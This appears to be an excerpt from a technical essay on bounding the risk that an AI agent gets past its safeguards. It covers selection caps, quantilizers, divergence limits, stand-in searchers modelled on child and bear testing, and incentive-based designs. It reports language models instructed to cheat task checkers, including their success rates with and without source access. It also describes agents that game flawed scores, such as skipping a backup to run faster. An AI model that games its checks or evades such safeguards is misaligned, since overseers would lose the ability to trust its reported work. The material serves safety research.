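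An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps show why the amount of selection matters. A language model has three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 49 per cent each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2 per cent and an acceptability of 0.4, but it exploits a flaw in the reward. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively, so the worst output scores highest.

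A single draft has an average acceptability of 0.74. The best of four drafts averages 0.84, because selection mostly removes the mediocre output. But with 19 or more drafts, the average falls below that of a single draft, and with 100 drafts, selection picks the flawed output 87 per cent of the time. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar reversal for proxies whose errors have heavy tails.

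### Any score, including a hostile one

The proof of the cap doesn't depend on what the score measures. If the score is 1 for actions in $F$ and 0 for all others, instead of running time, the agent becomes a saboteur who recognizes every gap in the safeguard. With 100 drafts from $P$, this saboteur still gets a harmful action through at most once in 10,000 actions. This holds even if it has read the safeguard's code, as long as that knowledge affects only which draft it chooses.

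The cap is an unusual adversary model because it lets the selector have full knowledge and any aim, and limits only how much probability it can move. Standard models limit what the adversary sees but not how it uses the information. Because the cap allows any aim, it also covers an agent without malicious intent.

Randomness provides the protection, which *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) compares to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort. Quicksort is fast on random lists but slow on some particular ones, so shuffling protects against somebody who picks a slow list on purpose. It would achieve nothing if the lists were already random. The paper makes the comparison because, in its examples, the states with faulty rewards are exactly the ones the agent prefers.

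Their calculation is a cap in another form. An agent can stay in any state it likes, and observes a reward between 0 and 1 for each. In 0.1 per cent of the states the observed reward is wrong, and these may be the worst possible states for it to be wrong in. If the agent simply picks the state with the highest observed reward, it may end up in a faulty one and get a true reward of 0. Suppose it instead picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least 0.968. If rewards are spread fairly evenly, at least 3.2 per cent of states qualify, so the agent picks a faulty state with a probability of at most $0.1/3.2$, or about 3.2 per cent. Its expected true reward is then at least $0.968\times0.968\approx0.94$, so it loses at most about 0.06. Under this rule, no state is more than about 32 times as likely to be picked as it would be if the agent chose uniformly among all states.

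### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, turned this idea into a general design, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced. Taylor's quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, ranked by score, with $q$ now a number between 0 and 1. An action in the top fraction has probability $P(a)/q$, and an action below it has probability zero. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains.) The cap is therefore $1/q$. For any measure of cost $c(a)\ge0$,

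$$\mathbb E_{a\sim Q}[c(a)]\le\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{a\sim P}[c(a)],$$

so a quantilizer that draws from the top 1 per cent has an expected cost at most 100 times that of the base distribution. The deployer doesn't need to know the cost function. The failure rate is the special case in which an action in $F$ costs 1 and any other costs nothing.

The converse also holds. If a strategy gave some action $a$ a probability greater than $P(a)/q$, an opponent could put all the cost on that action, and the inequality would fail. The guarantee therefore holds for every possible cost function exactly when the strategy gives each action $a$ a probability of at most $P(a)/q$. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score under this cap by giving the best actions as much probability as the cap allows and working downwards until the probability runs out.

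A deployer can approximate it by having the agent write 1,000 drafts and submitting one of the top ten at random. Each draft has at most a one-in-ten chance of being submitted, so the cap is $1{,}000/10=100$, the same as for best-of-100. The score is usually a little better. A draw from the top 1 per cent beats a fresh ordinary draft 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the best of 100. This method requires ten times as many drafts as best-of-100.

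### Why a limit on the average is too weak

Researchers who tune language models often measure how far a model has moved from its base distribution by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the same factor:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{a\sim Q}\big[\log w(a)\big].$$

A cap of $\kappa$ implies a divergence of at most $\log\kappa$ nats, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm, so a cap of $e\approx2.72$ implies at most one nat. A bound on the divergence doesn't imply a cap, and for rare failures the difference between the two is very large.

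Suppose a deployer limits the divergence to one nat and asks how high the failure rate $x=Q(F)$ could go when $P(F)=p=10^{-6}$. The cheapest way to reach a rate of $x$ is to scale all of $F$ up evenly and everything else down evenly, which costs

$$x\log\frac xp+(1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-p}.$$

At $x=0.095$ the first term is $0.095\times\log 95{,}000=0.095\times11.46\approx1.089$, and the second is $0.905\times(-0.0998)\approx-0.090$. The sum is almost exactly one nat, so the limit permits a failure rate of about 9.5 per cent, whereas the cap of $e$ permits about 2.72 in a million.

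An agent within the divergence limit could fail nine or ten times a day. Under the cap, the chance of even one failure in a year is at most 9.4 per cent. The divergence limit allows so many failures because it restricts only an average. A failure made 95,000 times likelier counts for only 11.5 nats, and failures occur less than a tenth of the time. To guarantee the same failure rate as the cap, the deployer would have to limit the divergence to a millionth of a nat.

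Best-of-$n$ shows how much information the average loses. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), its divergence from the base model is close to $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 nats for 100 drafts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends this to the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that give large values of $w$ more weight as their order $\alpha$ increases. For best-of-$n$ the bound is

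$$D_\alpha\le\frac1{\alpha-1}\log\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $D_\alpha$ becomes the divergence above, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it approaches $\log n$, where $n$ is the cap. By a standard inequality, $Q(F)\le\big(e^{D_\alpha}P(F)\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, so an upper bound on $D_\alpha$ gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

| What the deployer knows about best-of-100 | Value in nats | Highest failure rate it allows, if $P(F)=10^{-6}$ |
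|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3.6 | 31 per cent |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 3.9 | 0.7 per cent |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 4.4 | 0.02 per cent |
| The cap itself | 4.6 | 0.01 per cent |

The agent's behaviour is the same in all four rows. A deployer who records only the divergence can't rule out a rate 3,000 times higher than the true maximum.

### A dial for strength

Counting drafts gives a selector's strength in whole numbers. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimizer with a continuous power $k\ge0$. At $k=0$ it leaves the base distribution unchanged, the expected score never falls as $k$ rises, and in the limit all the probability moves to the highest scores. Their main example is the Boltzmann optimizer:

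$$Q_k(a)=\frac{P(a)\,e^{k g(a)}}{\sum_{b}P(b)\,e^{k g(b)}},$$

where $g$ is the score. It has the same form as Wu and Hilton's importance sampler, with $k$ in place of $1/T$. Among all distributions with a given KL divergence from $P$, one of this form has the highest expected score, much as the quantilizer does for a given cap.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the denominator is at least 1 and the cap is at most $e^k$. In the running example, $k$ values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give yearly bounds of 3.6, 9.4, 24 and 52 per cent, and $k=4.6$ gives about the same cap as best-of-100. The value of $k$ is only meaningful relative to the scale of the score. If the score is the number of seconds saved, with no upper limit, then $k$ does not imply a finite cap.

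Cross and colleagues focus mostly on agents with unlimited power, for which even tiny errors in scoring can be disastrous. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, and its scores agree with human preferences in three of the four positions. The agent gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. More generally, if no state of the world is perfect by human standards, a single wrongly scored state is enough for an unlimited optimizer to end up in the worst state. They stress that they prove only that such scores exist and do not address how likely training is to produce them.

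A cap changes the result when the base distribution rarely produces the bad state. With 20 switches there are about a million positions. If the agent's scores are wrong only for one disastrous position, a uniform base distribution proposes it about once in a million attempts, and a selector with a cap of 100 chooses it at most about once in 10,000 attempts. With only two switches the cap would achieve nothing, because a quarter of random positions cause a crash. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as one way forward.

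### Rounds multiply

An agent that reads its score, revises the winner and selects again is no longer choosing from one batch. Let the base process now be an agent that writes one draft per round, each a revision of the last, without selecting. If every round takes the best of $n$ revisions, then

$$Q(a_1,a_2,a_3)=\prod_{t=1}^{3}Q(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\ \le\ n^3\,P(a_1,a_2,a_3).$$

Three rounds of best-of-100 selection can multiply an outcome's probability by at most $100^3$, or a million. If the base process ends in $F$ with probability $10^{-6}$, the bound on the failure rate is $10^6\times10^{-6}=1$. That bound holds for any agent, so the deployer learns nothing from measuring $P(F)$.

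The true rate can also rise steeply. Suppose the harmful job requires three changes and an ordinary revision makes each one with probability 0.01, so that the base process makes all three with probability $10^{-6}$. Suppose also that each change makes the job faster than any draft without it. Then a round of 100 revisions finds the next change with probability $1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63$, and three rounds find all of them with probability $0.63^3\approx0.25$. If the agent instead wrote 300 complete jobs without feedback and submitted the fastest, the probability would be only 0.03 per cent. Working in rounds therefore makes failure about 850 times more likely with the same number of drafts.

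This happens only if each step improves the score. If only the third change made the job faster, the first two would occur only by chance, and the three rounds would end in failure about 0.006 per cent of the time, so the bound of 1 would be very loose. As with the approval code, the danger comes from feedback that rewards partial progress.

A deployer can limit the product of the draft counts across rounds instead of the count in each round. Three rounds of best-of-4, for example, have a cap of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Or the deployer can make the agent start each round from the original instructions with no memory of earlier scores, so that 300 drafts have a cap of 300. An agent that forgets gradually, like Zrnic and Hardt's progressive analysts, would fall somewhere in between, though their theorem doesn't supply a cap.

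### Harm spread over many actions

The same multiplication can occur across separate jobs, but not when each failure comes from a single action. Expected failures then add up, and the yearly total under best-of-100 is at most 100 times the base total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* assumes an unknown cost that adds up in this way. It treats a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action changes the state in which the next one takes place, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best policy. Under this assumption, quantilizing over many steps is not much harder than ordinary optimization.

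The assumption fails when two acceptable actions are harmful together. Deleting last week's backup and postponing tonight's may each occur in one of every 1,000 ordinary jobs. If they are independent, both occur in one job in a million. Selection capped at a factor of 100 can raise the probability of each to one in ten and of the pair to one in 100, which is a 10,000-fold increase for the pair. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

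Applying one cap to a whole day's plan avoids the multiplication but leaves little room for selection. If the 100 actions share a cap of 100 equally, each gets a factor of $100^{1/100}\approx1.05$, enough to discard about the worst 4.5 per cent of drafts. Everitt and colleagues describe a further problem with choosing whole plans at random from the best ones. Many different plans may get their high scores from the same faulty state, so a random choice among them offers no protection. Their remedy requires the plans to draw their reward from separate sets of states, which they consider impractical because it takes too much data, memory and computation.

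### Who enforces the cap

A deployer can enforce best-of-$n$ with an outside program that requests drafts, counts and scores them, and submits one, but the program can't count choices the model makes before it produces a draft. A model that considers fifty alternatives in its reasoning has already selected among them, and training for high scores selects too. The deployer can account for this by defining $P$ as the output distribution of the trained model with its reasoning switched on, so that the measured $P(F)$ includes those choices. That measurement goes out of date when the model or its reasoning time changes.

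An agent limited to a few drafts could also get around the limit by delegating, for example by writing a script that tries a million variants of the job. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. For a coding agent, however, writing a script that searches for better settings is ordinary work. The cap still applies to launching the script, but if such launches are common in $P$, the cap hardly constrains them. The protection then depends on whether the tester followed such scripts through to their results when estimating $P(F)$.

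An approximate quantilizer may lose the guarantee entirely. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that if a strategy gives any probability to an action outside the base distribution, its possible loss is unlimited, because nothing in the demonstrations limits the loss from that action. Penalizing unusual behaviour in the score doesn't solve this. *When to use quantilization* explains that an agent maximizing the score minus the penalty tends to settle on one fixed action, and all the hidden loss may come from that action.

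### Whether ordinary behaviour is safe

The cap multiplies the base distribution's failure rate, so any error in measuring that rate is multiplied too. If the true rate is five times the estimate, the true bound is five times the calculated one. Under best-of-100, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is at most 1 per cent takes about 1.1 billion trials without a failure, or 30,000 years of work at 100 actions a day.

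The base rate depends on what one randomizes over. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to a good state with an observed reward just below 1, and all the others lead to a faulty state with an observed reward of exactly 1 and a true reward of zero. With 100 actions, the faulty state has a probability of 99 per cent if the base distribution is uniform over actions, but 50 per cent if it is uniform over the two states. Two common ways of adding randomness to a learning agent fail in this example because they randomize over actions.

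Carey's analysis requires the demonstrations that define the base distribution to reflect anything the designers leave out of the score, so that the average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour is at most some $k$. A quantilizer's hidden cost is then at most $k/q$. This is the best available guarantee if the score can only overstate an action's true value. If the score can also understate it by any amount, only pure imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee, because ordinary actions might have large unseen benefits that offset their unseen harms, and selection could remove the benefits while keeping the harms. The failure rate in the running example avoids this problem because it counts only harms.

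### What the cap costs in usefulness

The inequality that protects the deployer applies to every set of actions, including the set $G^*$ of good solutions:

$$Q(G^*)\le\kappa\,P(G^*).$$

If an ordinary draft solves a hard task once in 10,000 attempts, an agent with a cap of 100 solves it at most 1 per cent of the time. A cap can therefore be both safe and useful only where good solutions are much more common than failures that the safeguard misses. This is probably the case for shortening a maintenance job, but probably not for finding an exceptional solution that nobody has tried before.

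For ordinary work, a small cap on the number of drafts keeps much of the benefit. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* proves that the best of $n$ drafts beats one ordinary draft with probability $n/(n+1)$. The best of four drafts therefore wins 80 per cent of the time and the best of 100 wins 99 per cent, but going from four to 100 multiplies the bound on the failure rate by 25. In the running example, the yearly bound at four drafts is about 14 per cent. The win rate doesn't measure the size of the improvement, so it may understate the value of further drafts when a few are far better than the rest.

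Carey tested the trade-off on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded being far to the right, and the optimizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill without driving to the finish. In Hopper, a one-legged robot was scored on leaning forward, so the optimizer leaned until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring part of a set of human attempts, did better than the optimizers on all three tasks by the true measure.

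The quantilizer that used the top 1 per cent did much better on Hopper than plain imitation of all the human attempts, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Video Pinball was the only one of the three tasks for which the theory gave a guarantee. Carey points out that the learned quantilizers only approximate the ideal one, because they have only a sample from the base distribution.

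According to *When to use quantilization*, selection is worth its risk only if some actions are fairly common in the base distribution and also score much better than its average. If all ordinary drafts score about the same, selection multiplies the possible harm for almost no gain, so the deployer should let the agent submit its first draft.

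## The view that safeguards should be tested against a stand-in searcher

A selection cap is useful only if the deployer can measure how often ordinary proposals fail and can account for every choice the agent makes, including those inside its reasoning. Another approach avoids both problems by using a stand-in. The deployer gives some other searcher a stated budget and stated information, lets it loose on the safeguard and records how often it gets through. Write $\Pi$ for the population of searchers, $b$ for the budget and $i$ for the information. The guarantee is

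$$\Pr_{s\sim\Pi}\big[s\text{ gets through the safeguard within budget }b,\text{ knowing }i\big]\le\delta .$$

A guarantee based on a stand-in searcher covers a random member of a population that the tester can recruit, rather than every strategy within a query budget, as a black-box guarantee does. An experiment can therefore check it. American rules have specified a test of this kind for medicine bottles since the 1970s.

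### A panel of young children

A small child who opens a bottle of pills means no harm. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates the packaging of such products, and its *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs* define a child-resistant package as one that is "significantly difficult" for children under five to open. Section 1700.20 of the commission's regulations, available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, describes step by step how to test whether a package meets that standard.

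The tester starts with 50 children aged 42 to 51 months, who work in pairs in a familiar place, such as their nursery school. The tester hands both children the same kind of package and says, "Please try to open this for me." Each child has up to five minutes and may bang or pry at the package, and talk to and watch the other child. The tester encourages a child who gives up, but offers no reward and doesn't call the test a game.

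If either child still has a closed package, the tester opens another one in front of them, at normal speed and without explaining how. The tester also tells them they can use their teeth, unless both have already done so. The children then try for another five minutes. A package passes if at least 85 per cent of the children fail to open it in the first five minutes and at least 80 per cent fail over the full ten.

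The first period models search with feedback under a time budget, since the child can learn from a lid that shifts a little. Children watching each other are like several copies of an agent writing to the same notes. The demonstration models leaked knowledge, as when a child has seen a parent open the bottle. It gives the child much less than white-box access, because the child sees the lid come off once and never sees how it works inside. The second mark also covers the extra time and the hint about teeth, so comparing the two marks doesn't show how much the leak contributes by itself.

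When results are near the limit, the tester recruits more children in groups of 50. The counts below are cumulative, and "continue" means recruiting another group.

| Children tested | Openings in the first 5 minutes: pass / continue / fail | Openings in the full 10 minutes: pass / continue / fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–3 / 4–10 / 11 or more | 0–5 / 6–14 / 15 or more |
| 100 | 4–10 / 11–18 / 19 or more | 6–15 / 16–24 / 25 or more |
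| 150 | 11–18 / 19–25 / 26 or more | 16–25 / 26–34 / 35 or more |
| 200 | 19–30 / none / 31 or more | 26–40 / none / 41 or more |

The first row is strict. If exactly 15 per cent of children could open a package in five minutes, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that three or fewer out of 50 would open it, assuming the children don't influence each other. The last row passes borderline packages, since 30 out of 200 is exactly 15 per cent. Even if none of the first 50 children opens the package, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 5.8 per cent of such children could open it.

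The panel also leaves out some of the children the rule is meant to protect. Its oldest members are four years and three months old, but the definition covers children under five, and a child of four and a half is probably a better searcher than most of the panel.

A lid that nobody could open would pass the children's test, so a separate panel tests whether adults can use the package. At least 90 per cent of 100 adults aged 50 to 70 must open the package within five minutes, then open a second one and close it properly within a minute. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced a panel aged 18 to 45 with this older one, whose members are more likely to struggle with a stiff cap.

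### Packaging against a poisoner

Someone who wants to poison a stranger's pills can buy the bottle, take it home and work on it with tools for a week. Nearly any package would fail a timed test against this person, and federal drug rules don't include such a test. The eCFR's *Tamper-evident packaging requirements for over-the-counter (OTC) human drug products* calls for a seal or other barrier that can reasonably be expected to leave visible evidence if someone breaches or removes it.

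The child test limits the probability of a breach, while the drug rule is meant to limit the probability of a breach that the buyer doesn't notice. The drug rule is aimed at a malicious opponent, since a manufacturer who wants an exemption has to describe how it reduces the risk of "malicious adulteration". The rule is also meant to make tampering harder, but through design requirements instead of experiments. The package must either be "distinctive by design", meaning that nobody can duplicate it with commonly available materials or processes, or have a seal or barrier with an identifying characteristic, such as a pattern or logo. The label must describe the seal in a place where the description survives if the seal is gone.

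The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the first version in November 1982, according to its 1992 compliance policy guide. The agency initially called such packaging "tamper-resistant". Packaging Network's *FDA Amends Regs on 'Tamper-Resistant' Packaging* (1998) reports that the FDA changed the term on labels to "tamper evident", which describes the guarantee better.

A bottle of acetaminophen tablets on a pharmacy shelf usually has to meet both rules. Testers remove any tamper-resistant feature before giving the package to children, unless it is part of the child-resistant design, so the seal can't help a weak cap pass the test. For the maintenance agent, the equivalent of the seal would be a record that shows whether the backup ran and that the agent can't alter. The record would not stop the agent from skipping the backup.

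### An hour of effort from bears

Grizzly bears are closer to a score-seeking agent than nursery-school children are, because the bears badly want the food inside the container. The Interagency Grizzly Bear Committee, a group of American wildlife and land agencies, certifies food containers and bins by testing them on captive bears. Its *Bear-Resistant Products Testing Program Testing Protocol* (2026) has testers put food or a scent inside the container and smear a little honey, peanut butter or fish oil on its seams, gaps and latches, which draws the bears to the weak points much as a hint would.

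The test allows 60 minutes of "bear contact time", which includes biting, clawing, pounding and rolling but not excessive licking or pushing the container along the ground. The clock stops if a bear takes the container into the water. The committee measures effort instead of elapsed time because a searcher that has lost interest isn't testing the safeguard. Most coolers, canisters and boxes fail if a gap, tear or hole of a quarter of an inch appears at any point.

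Bears sometimes get bored, especially with metal products, and the protocol calls this "testing fatigue". For lightweight metal boxes, testers can then finish with a technical evaluation, which checks features such as metal thickness and gap width against design limits drawn from more than ten years of tests.

The bears also improve with practice. Chelsea Davis, who manages the bear centre at Washington State University, says in Daily Fly's *WSU bears test products meant to confound their wild cousins* that they remember tricks that work on different products. A practised captive bear is probably a stronger searcher than most wild ones, which makes the test conservative. The Wildlife Management Institute (2023) described a separate programme that uses captive black bears, so the choice of stand-in can depend on which animal the container has to keep out.

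A pass still supports only a modest claim. The committee says that certified products are not "bear-proof", and Randy Gravatt, who coordinates tests at a centre that works with the committee, told Outdoor Life that bears with unlimited time will get into nearly everything. The testers also try only one example of each model. If bears breached a container at a constant rate per minute, an hour without a breach would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the average time to a breach is more than 20 minutes.

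### Searching for failures in trained agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind applied a similar idea to software in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). Their searcher chose starting conditions for a trained agent, checked whether the agent failed, and chose again until it did. The searcher was a black-box adaptive adversary, except that it had to stay within the conditions the agent would ordinarily meet. One agent controlled a simulated human body that had to stay standing, and the body fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

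Their searcher used a failure predictor trained on earlier, clumsier versions of the same agent. It drew many ordinary starting positions, picked the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and ran the agent from there. A typical search found a fall after 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing needed. In a driving simulator the reduction was 198-fold. Picking the highest-rated of $n$ positions can raise the failure rate by at most a factor of $n$, so the 3,100-fold gain required screening at least 3,100 positions for each one run. This was practical because the predictor took far less computation than the simulation.

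They also tried a simpler searcher, which replayed the starting positions that had made the agent fall during training. For one of the five humanoid agents, it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those positions, though it still fell from others. A tester with only that searcher would have reported no failures for an unsafe agent. The better searcher also depends on an assumption, that the final agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed.

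### A budget of three attempts

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests one kind of safeguard, the programs that check whether a language-model agent has completed a task. Some of the tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. The researchers first moved each checker into a separate environment that receives only the agent's output files. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then looked for ways to get full marks without doing the task. It could read the checker's source code and had three attempts per round. Whenever it succeeded, the same model repaired the checker. The cycle ran for at most 15 rounds and cost about \$1.45 per task, excluding some unmetered calls.

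Stronger models that had taken no part in the repairs then attacked the checkers, with three attempts per task under each condition. Their instructions were to get the reward without doing the task, and a judge model had to confirm that a rewarded attempt really was a cheat. For Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks, the share of attempts that succeeded was:

| What the model had | Original checker | After separation | After the repairs |
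|---|---|---|---|
| The task and its workspace | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| The same, with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The same, with the checker's source instead of the list | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary attempts to do the task | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Like the adult panel, the last row shows whether a safeguard still lets legitimate attempts through. Removing the checks that protect legitimate solutions lowered the success rate of attacks with source access to 57.5 per cent, but ordinary attempts then passed only 71.2 per cent of the time.

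The study's design also suggests that a tester can make up for a weak stand-in by telling it more than the real agent will know. When Opus 5 had no access to the source code, it succeeded in 25.8 per cent of attempts if Luna had earlier searched without the code, and in 12.1 per cent if Luna had searched with it.

Repeated searching also matters. After a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks collected in advance, Opus 5 with source access still had a success rate of 72.5 per cent or higher. As with Tseng and colleagues' Go defences, the repair worked much less well against new attacks than against known ones.

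### What a clean result covers

The case for this view is that it replaces arguments about what the agent is like with a measurement. People can test a lid against children or bears without a theory of how either solves problems. But the measurement only applies to the conditions tested, as the same study shows. On 53 tasks from KernelBench, which ask for faster programs for graphics processors, GPT-5.6-Sol never succeeded against the separated checkers without the source code, but succeeded at least once on every task when it had the code. A tester whose stand-in couldn't read the source would have certified all 53.

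"No better informed" is hard to define because more information doesn't always make a searcher stronger. In the table above, the list of known exploits made Opus 5 more successful against the original checkers but less successful against the separated ones, probably because the list was out of date by then and the model kept trying the exploits on it. A deployer therefore can't assume that a safeguard that stops a well-informed stand-in will also stop every agent that knows less.

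The choice of searcher can also change the verdict on similar material. Zeng and colleagues had three models look for cheats without source access, and the models found some in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) used an automated auditor on ten agent benchmarks and reports near-perfect rates of cheating on nine, including Terminal-Bench. The two searches differed in method and may have used different versions of the benchmark, so the gap doesn't measure the strength of either searcher. But a deployer who had commissioned only the first search would have thought that nearly half the tasks were sound.

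The number of attempts given to the stand-in searcher needs the same care. Opus 5 could initially cheat on 295 tasks across the study's three collections without extra information, and after the repairs it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. For any one task, three failures show with 95 per cent confidence only that an attempt succeeds less than 63 per cent of the time. If the true rate were 10 per cent, a checker would have a 73 per cent chance of withstanding three independent attempts but only a 0.5 per cent chance of withstanding 50.

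In the running example, a tester could let the stand-in take a full day's 100 actions, with feedback, and count the days on which a harmful action gets through. A yearly risk of 1 per cent then requires a daily rate of at most $2.75\times10^{-5}$, which takes about 109,000 clean days to establish. That is 10.9 million actions, the same number that frequency testing needed. Using a stand-in shortens the test only if it gets harmful actions through more often than the real agent would. If a stand-in told to cause harm succeeds at least a thousand times as often, 108 clean days are enough. But justifying the figure of a thousand still requires a theory of the agent.

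A safeguard's test result depends on which model does the searching. Given source access and three attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 58.8 per cent of the same repaired Terminal-Bench checkers at least once, GPT-5.6-Sol 61.8 per cent and Opus 5 71.6 per cent. A certificate therefore has to name the searcher as well as the product. The bear committee already withdraws the result if a manufacturer changes anything but the colour, and can revoke a certificate after failures in the field. A firm that upgrades its maintenance agent has changed the searcher, so it would also need to repeat the test.

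Repeating the test needn't be expensive. The firm has the new model before deploying it, so it can use that model as the stand-in, giving it the source code and telling it to get past the safeguard. The stand-in is then as capable as the agent if it tries, but a model trained to refuse such requests might make only half-hearted attempts. The test would need a minimum amount of effort, such as a set number of distinct and serious attempts, before a clean result counts.

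## The view that the agent is a self-interested party, not an attacker

A tester has to tell a searcher standing in for the agent to get past the safeguard, and may have to require a minimum amount of effort. The real agent gets no such instruction and has a reason to work around the safeguard only when that improves its score. The deployer could therefore try to design the scoring so that working around the safeguard never helps.

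Write $U(S)$ for the score that strategy $S$ can expect. The black-box guarantee runs over every strategy within the query budget. The incentive version runs only over the strategies with the highest expected score:

$$\forall S\in\arg\max_{S'}U(S'):\quad \Pr\big[\exists t\le q:\ a_t\in F_t\big]\le\delta .$$

The adversarial guarantees hold whatever the agent's aim is, but in the self-interested model that aim determines which strategies the analysis must consider. The deployer can change this set of strategies by changing $U$, without changing the safeguard.

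### Machines that back up each other's files

Distributed computing has a worked-out model of self-interested parties. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) presents a backup service for groups such as 500 students in a dormitory, whose computers store copies of each other's files without a central administrator. A computer may depart from the agreed protocol because it is broken, or because its owner would rather not give up the disk space. The classical approach treats every departure as a fault and assumes a limit on the number of faulty machines, an assumption that fails if every owner gains by cheating.

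BAR stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. A Byzantine machine may do anything, for any reason. An altruistic machine follows the protocol even when cheating would benefit it. A rational machine departs from the protocol if and only if this raises its net benefit. A known utility function calculates that benefit from the storage the machine receives and the bandwidth and computation it uses. The service doesn't rely on altruistic machines. At most $(n-2)/3$ of its $n$ machines may be Byzantine and all the others may be rational, so a group of 20 can tolerate six Byzantine machines and fourteen rational ones.

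The weaker of the paper's two guarantees is that the service keeps working whatever the rational machines do in their own interest. The stronger one adds that following the protocol exactly is each rational machine's best choice. To achieve the stronger guarantee, Aiyer and colleagues removed the gains from cheating one by one. For example, at one step a machine must forward a command or report that no command arrived. A selfish machine would always send the report, because it is shorter, so the protocol pads the report to the length of the longest possible command. A machine that sends its timeouts early or late must send the others an extra message, called a penance, which uses more resources than the bad timing can be expected to save. A machine that signs a promise to store a file, then signs a reply containing the wrong data, has in effect signed proof of its own misbehavior.

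The proof goes through the possible deviations message by message. For each message, the designers show that no machine gains by leaving it out, changing it, mistiming it or sending more than it should. The protocol is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no machine gains by deviating alone. The designers thought that testing against a list of known attacks would not have been enough, because selfish machines can use arbitrarily subtle tactics. Their method works because the protocol has only a few types of message. An agent that writes its own scripts has no short list of possible actions, so nobody can check its deviations one at a time.

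### Parties that obey, and parties that fear being caught

Cryptography's semi-honest party is much milder than any of these. When several people jointly compute something from their private data, this party follows the protocol exactly but studies every message it receives to see what else it can learn. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009) describes this mainly as a model of accidental leaks between people who essentially trust each other. The model doesn't suit the maintenance agent. A cryptographic protocol specifies every message, so following it leaves little room for harm, but "make the job faster" leaves almost everything open, and an agent can skip the backup without disobeying any instruction.

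Aumann and Lindell proposed a model between the semi-honest party and the fully malicious one. Their covert adversary is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. A protocol has deterrence factor $\varepsilon$ (not the failure rate that $\varepsilon$ stood for earlier) if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least $\varepsilon$. In their two-party protocol, one side prepares $\ell$ encrypted copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check them. Someone who corrupts a single copy escapes only if it is the one left closed. With a further precaution that splits each input into $m$ pieces, the factor is

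$$\varepsilon=\Big(1-\frac1\ell\Big)\big(1-2^{-m+1}\big),$$

which is one half for $\ell=m=3$ and about nine tenths for $\ell=m=10$. At one half, the protocol is slower than the semi-honest version only by a constant factor, and for all but small computations it is much cheaper than the fully malicious versions known at the time.

The guarantee of detection covers all adversaries, malicious ones included. An assumption about motives enters only afterwards, when somebody concludes that a party facing these odds won't try. That division is useful for the agent. Suppose that skipping the backup gains $g$ points, and that a later check discovers the omission with probability $d$, cancels the gain and deducts a further $L$ points. Skipping doesn't pay if

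$$(1-d)\,g\le d\,L,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad L\ge g\,\frac{1-d}{d}.$$

To deter an agent that gains 20 points from an omission, a check that catches half of all omissions needs a penalty of 20, and one that catches 1 per cent needs a penalty of 1,980. Deterrence can therefore work with a check that misses half of all omissions, provided that the agent responds to the penalty, whereas a worst-case guarantee for the running example allowed a safeguard to miss at most about one harmful action in 3.6 million.

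### An attacker with a price list

Garay, Katz and colleagues, in *Rational Protocol Design* (2013), put incentives into the attacker instead of the participants. The designer publishes a protocol, and then the attacker picks the best attack on it. The attacker gets $\gamma_p$ for learning private inputs and $\gamma_c$ for falsifying the result, and pays $\gamma_\$$ for each participant it corrupts, so its expected payoff is

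$$\gamma_c\Pr[\text{false result}]+\gamma_p\Pr[\text{privacy broken}]-\gamma_\$\,\mathbb E[\text{number corrupted}].$$

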